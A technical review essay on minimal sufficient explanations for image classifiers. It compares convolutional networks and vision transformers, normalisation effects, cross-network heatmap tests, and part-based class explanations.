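The appendix includes histograms of MSE sizes, and Jiang and colleagues note that undistilled transformers need larger MSEs on a significant number of images. But it does not give median counts or show how much of each total comes from the most extreme images. The times it reports for finding all the sub-explanations are also means, 30 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 765 for Swin-T.

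Over three training runs, the count at the 50% level was 6,349 ± 488 for Swin-T, 3,731 ± 1,257 for DeiT-S and 432 ± 65 for the distilled DeiT-S. The differences between designs are therefore not due to chance variation between training runs, but the same few images could still inflate the mean in every run.

Changing the baseline gives a better control for size. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the blurred baseline with a grey one, Swin-T had 10.03 MSEs per image, averaging 6.99 patches, and ResNet-50 had 6.62, averaging 7.65. The two models then had about the same number of possible sets, roughly 1,250 for Swin-T and 1,320 for ResNet-50, but Swin-T still had 1,374 sub-explanations, compared with 234 for ResNet-50.

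This supports the claim that Swin-T keeps more confidence on partial evidence, but the difference shrank from 24-fold to about sixfold. For ConvNeXt-T, the count fell from 5,360 to 769. The grey baseline also reversed the finding that Swin-T has larger MSEs than ResNet-50.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower counts to distortion caused by the grey areas. Alternatively, the blurred background may contain some evidence that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T use and ResNet-50 does not. In either case, ResNet-50 is known to have trouble with masked pictures, so its low count does not prove that it combines patches like a logical AND.

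### The effect of normalisation

To find out why ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues changed parts of their design and retrained them. They first reduced the area over which each layer combines information, using 3-by-3 filters in ConvNeXt-T and smaller attention windows in Swin-T's early layers. The number of sub-explanations at the 50% level fell by about 40%.

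They then changed the normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a suitable range. It replaces each value $x$ with

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ is a variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The types of normalisation differ in which values they average. During training, batch normalisation calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for one feature at a time, over many pictures. Layer normalisation calculates them over all the different features of a single picture, and group normalisation does so over groups of features.

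| Network with smaller filters or windows | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations, 50% level | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, layer normalisation | 9.31 | 6.56 | 3,090 | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt, group normalisation | 6.60 | 7.96 | 7,477 | 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt, batch normalisation | 9.31 | 6.50 | 673 | 80.8% |
| Swin, layer normalisation | 8.11 | 7.46 | 4,276 | 81.1% |
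| Swin, group normalisation | 6.57 | 9.42 | 7,039 | 81.1% |
| Swin, batch normalisation | 9.40 | 7.18 | 943 | 80.6% |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced the count by 78% in both networks. The two ConvNeXt versions have the same number of MSEs and almost the same average MSE size, so the simple size effect cannot explain the drop between them. Only a difference in the number of very large MSEs could still explain it. The increase with group normalisation is weaker evidence because larger MSEs could account for most of it.

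Batch normalisation made ConvNeXt less compositional but not more disjunctive, because the number of MSEs stayed at 9.31. Jiang and colleagues write that their changes did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, but both batch-normalised networks were slightly less accurate than the layer-normalised versions.

They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong features dominate the decision. In the last block of both networks, the strongest features stood out much more with batch normalisation than with the other two types of normalisation. A network that depends on a few features would lose confidence quickly once the patches containing them disappear.

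The thousands of sub-explanations might come partly from layer normalisation rather than from a different way of combining evidence. After training, batch normalisation keeps $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ fixed at values from the training data, while layer normalisation recalculates them for every picture. If masking weakens the signals inside the network, layer normalisation can scale them up again. Freezing layer normalisation's $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ at their values for the full picture would help distinguish between these two explanations.

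The number of sub-explanations depends on training as well as on design choices such as normalisation. Distillation sharply reduced it in DeiT-S without a switch to batch normalisation. Training and design also both affect the number of MSEs, which modern training raised from 6.76 for ResNet-50 to between 9.5 and 11.0 for the three newer versions.

Jiang and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better. Compositional networks may be harder to fool by altering a few local features, and their confidence can be partial when only part of an object is visible. A disjunctive network may be better when someone needs a firm answer even though part of the object is blocked from view.

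### Testing one network on another's regions

Counts do not show whether two networks use the same parts of a picture. Jiang and colleagues studied this with cross-testing. They made an iGOS++ heatmap for one network and used it to calculate a second network's insertion score. Networks differ in their usual confidence, so they rescaled each score $s$ as

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

where $t$ is the second network's average confidence on full images and $b$ is its average confidence on completely blurred ones. The table shows some of the results.

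| Network tested | Map from VGG19 | Map from ResNet-50 | Map from ConvNeXt-T | Map from Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Networks of the same type usually did better on each other's maps. The scores were also asymmetric. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's maps, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that newer networks probably use most of those features plus others.

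The asymmetry may also arise because newer networks are better at recognising partly hidden objects, whichever region is visible. Rescaling does not correct for this, because it uses only unblurred and completely blurred pictures. Testing every network on regions revealed in random order would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this general ability.

Comparisons between networks also depend on the quality of the heatmaps. With a grey baseline, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.71 with VGG19's maps and 0.68 with its own. A network's own map should show its evidence at least as well as another network's map does, so the search seems to have worked poorly for ConvNeXt-T with this baseline. VGG19's score of 0.32 with the same ConvNeXt-T maps is therefore weak evidence that the two networks use different features.

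There is some independent evidence that the networks use the pictures differently. ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet-50 have accuracies of 82.1%, 81.2% and 80.0%, and when Jiang and colleagues averaged their predictions, accuracy rose to 82.9%. Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes, although they can do so even if they rely on the same regions.

### The dispute over architectures

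In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the networks averaged between 7 and 13 MSEs per image. The study also found thousands of sub-explanations, which by definition fall short of the 90% threshold. Chockler and colleagues count these as explanations when they cite the study as evidence that the older search can return thousands of explanations for one image. They consider it unlikely that a picture of a dog has so many.

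Individual images can have more. The distilled DeiT-S had 50 MSEs for a photograph of a school bus, even though no two were allowed to overlap by more than half. This is still far fewer than thousands, and many of the 50 may be variations on the same few regions.

Chockler and colleagues also disagree with Jiang and colleagues, who group ConvNeXt with the undistilled transformers. Using their own program, MultEX, Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt decides much like ResNet-50 and that both differ from a vision transformer. Their tables support this conclusion under one definition of an explanation but not under the other. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show the share of ImageNet pictures that had more than one separate explanation.

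| Network | Region must keep the top label | Region must also keep 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 98% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% |

ConvNeXt is close to ResNet-50 when a region only has to keep the label, but closer to the transformer when the region must also keep most of the confidence. Chockler and colleagues also observe that ConvNeXt needs few pixels for its answer but many for high confidence. One would expect this of a compositional network, so the two studies are easier to reconcile on ConvNeXt than their conclusions suggest.

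The result for the transformer, ViT-B/32, is harder to reconcile with the claim that transformers keep their answers on partial evidence. However, MultEX favours compact regions, so it may miss the regions used by a network that combines scattered patches. ViT-B/32 also differs from the transformers that Jiang and colleagues studied, and it is the least accurate of the three networks in the table.

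In a larger comparison, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to find small sets of pixels that were enough to keep the top label, for 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The sets covered 5% to 8% of the picture for ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional family, and EVA, a family of very large vision transformers. They covered 10% to 16% for ordinary vision transformers, 13% to 14% for ResNet-152 and 23% to 25% for Inception, another convolutional family. Convolutional networks were at both ends of this range, so whether a network uses convolution or attention does not determine how much of a picture it needs.

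Comparing the locations of the pixels gives a slightly different result. On correctly classified images, the sets for ConvNeXt overlapped more with those for an ordinary vision transformer (Sørensen–Dice coefficient 0.30) than with those for ResNet-152 (0.16). This fits Jiang and colleagues' grouping better than Chockler and colleagues' grouping.

Even so, low overlap does not prove that two networks use different evidence. Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked set for each network, and two networks may rank the same sets differently even when each set is sufficient for both. Cross-testing handles this case better because it runs the second network on the region found for the first.

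Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, which means learning details of the training pictures that don't apply to new ones. That seems doubtful, since the ConvNeXt and EVA networks were among the most accurate, at 88% to 89%. Small sets may also partly reflect the networks' tolerance of masked pictures, which could vary with their size and pre-training data.

Kelly and Chockler compared three networks and found that MobileNet, a small convolutional network, behaved more like Swin-T, a transformer, than like ResNet-50, another convolutional network. Together, these studies give little support to a simple division between convolutional networks and transformers. The best-supported finding is that batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of sub-explanations when other features of the design were held constant.

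### More sufficient regions and higher accuracy

The number of sufficient regions is also related to whether a network's answer is correct. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, counted minimal sufficient views, which are separate regions that each keep the network's top label when average colour values replace the rest of the image.

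The method adapts Carter and colleagues' backward selection to groups of pixels. It divides the image into 16 segments, removes the segment whose removal changes the confidence least, and divides what remains again. It repeats this until any further removal would change the label. In a photograph of an Egyptian cat, it found six views, including each ear and the stripes on the body.

Kawano and colleagues applied this to 50,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-101. The network was right for 53.8% of the images with one view, 80.8% of those with two, 90.5% of those with five and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Counting the views does not require the correct labels, so it could help identify doubtful predictions.

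Kelly and colleagues found a related but smaller effect. After they allowed for differences between networks, the pixel sets for wrong answers were larger than those for right answers by 2.6% of the image area.

Networks with more views on average also tended to be more accurate. Across 14 networks, the rank correlation between the average number of views and ImageNet accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.50 for average confidence. Kawano and colleagues varied the number of segments from 4 to 32, which changed the number of views, but the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.94. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was only 0.58 across 13 networks, too few to estimate it precisely.

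The networks studied by Jiang and colleagues show a similar but weaker pattern. The rank correlation between the number of MSEs and accuracy, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.56 across the 13 networks. The main exceptions are undistilled transformers, which have high accuracy but fairly few MSEs.

Kawano and colleagues suggest that networks do well partly because several views support their predictions, but the correlations do not establish this. Easy photographs may both contain more views and produce more correct answers. For example, ResNet-101 had more than five views for typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, but only one for pizzas without them and for some pictures that did not show pizza. Large objects also have room for more separate regions than small ones. In comparisons between networks, modern training may improve both accuracy and tolerance of masking.

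A stronger test would be to take photographs with several views, cover all but one view with realistic objects, and measure how often the network still classifies the photographs correctly. If the extra views matter in practice, a network with more of them should make fewer mistakes than one with fewer as coverage increases.

### From single photographs to a whole class

MSEs can also help describe how a network recognises a class, such as a species of bird. The main obstacle is that a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) solve this in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* by translating patches into named parts of the object.

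People label the parts in a small share of the images, 15% for two of the three datasets. For each unlabelled image, a program finds a similar labelled one and transfers the part names by matching the network's internal features. A beam search then finds MSEs made of irregular segments instead of square patches. The program replaces each segment with its part name, which turns an MSE into a set such as head, wing and beak.

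The last step is to choose a short list of these sets that covers as many photographs as possible. Suppose that in ten photographs of a bird, the head and beak are sufficient in numbers 1 to 5, the wing and tail in 4 to 8, and the body in 8 to 10. The program first chooses the head and beak, which cover five photographs. It then adds the wing and tail, which cover three more, and finally the body, which covers the last two. The description of the class is

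$$(\text{head} \wedge \text{beak}) \vee (\text{wing} \wedge \text{tail}) \vee \text{body}$$

Rathore and Tadepalli built such lists from 70% of the photographs in each class and measured how many of the other 30% they covered. This tests whether the same combinations of parts recur in new photographs, but not whether a combination is always sufficient. If the head and beak were enough in half of the photographs and failed in the rest, perhaps because the bird faced away, the rule would still be counted as covering the half where it works. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the lists cannot replace the network, because the same rule may apply to several classes.

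Errors in the part names add further uncertainty. The program correctly named 84% of the segments on average across 158 classes. If errors were independent, a rule with three parts and one segment per part would have all three names right only about 60% of the time.

Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about the position of parts, such as "head above body". They left the background out of these rules because they considered it uninformative, which reduced coverage. The omission makes the rules easier to read, but it could hide a serious fault. For example, a rule list without the background would be misleading for the network that distinguished huskies from wolves by snow or grass.

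### A pair of shorts classified as a racket

Chockler and colleagues describe a fault that a single explanation could easily miss. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket", and MultEX found three regions that each received the same label on their own. Two contained part of the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23. The third contained part of the player's shorts and no racket, with a confidence of 0.25.

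If a program had returned only one of the first two regions, the decision would have looked sound. A heatmap that marked both the racket and the player might not have raised suspicion either, since a reader could assume that the network needed to see them together. The separate regions show that it didn't need both, at least when the rest of the picture was masked.

The network's confidence was modest, and the example does not show how often it makes this mistake in ordinary photographs. To find out, a researcher could remove the racket from the photograph, or collect pictures of tennis players who are not holding one. If the network still predicted "racket", adding such pictures to its training data might correct the mistake, as a similar step did for the network that classified people as doctors or nurses.
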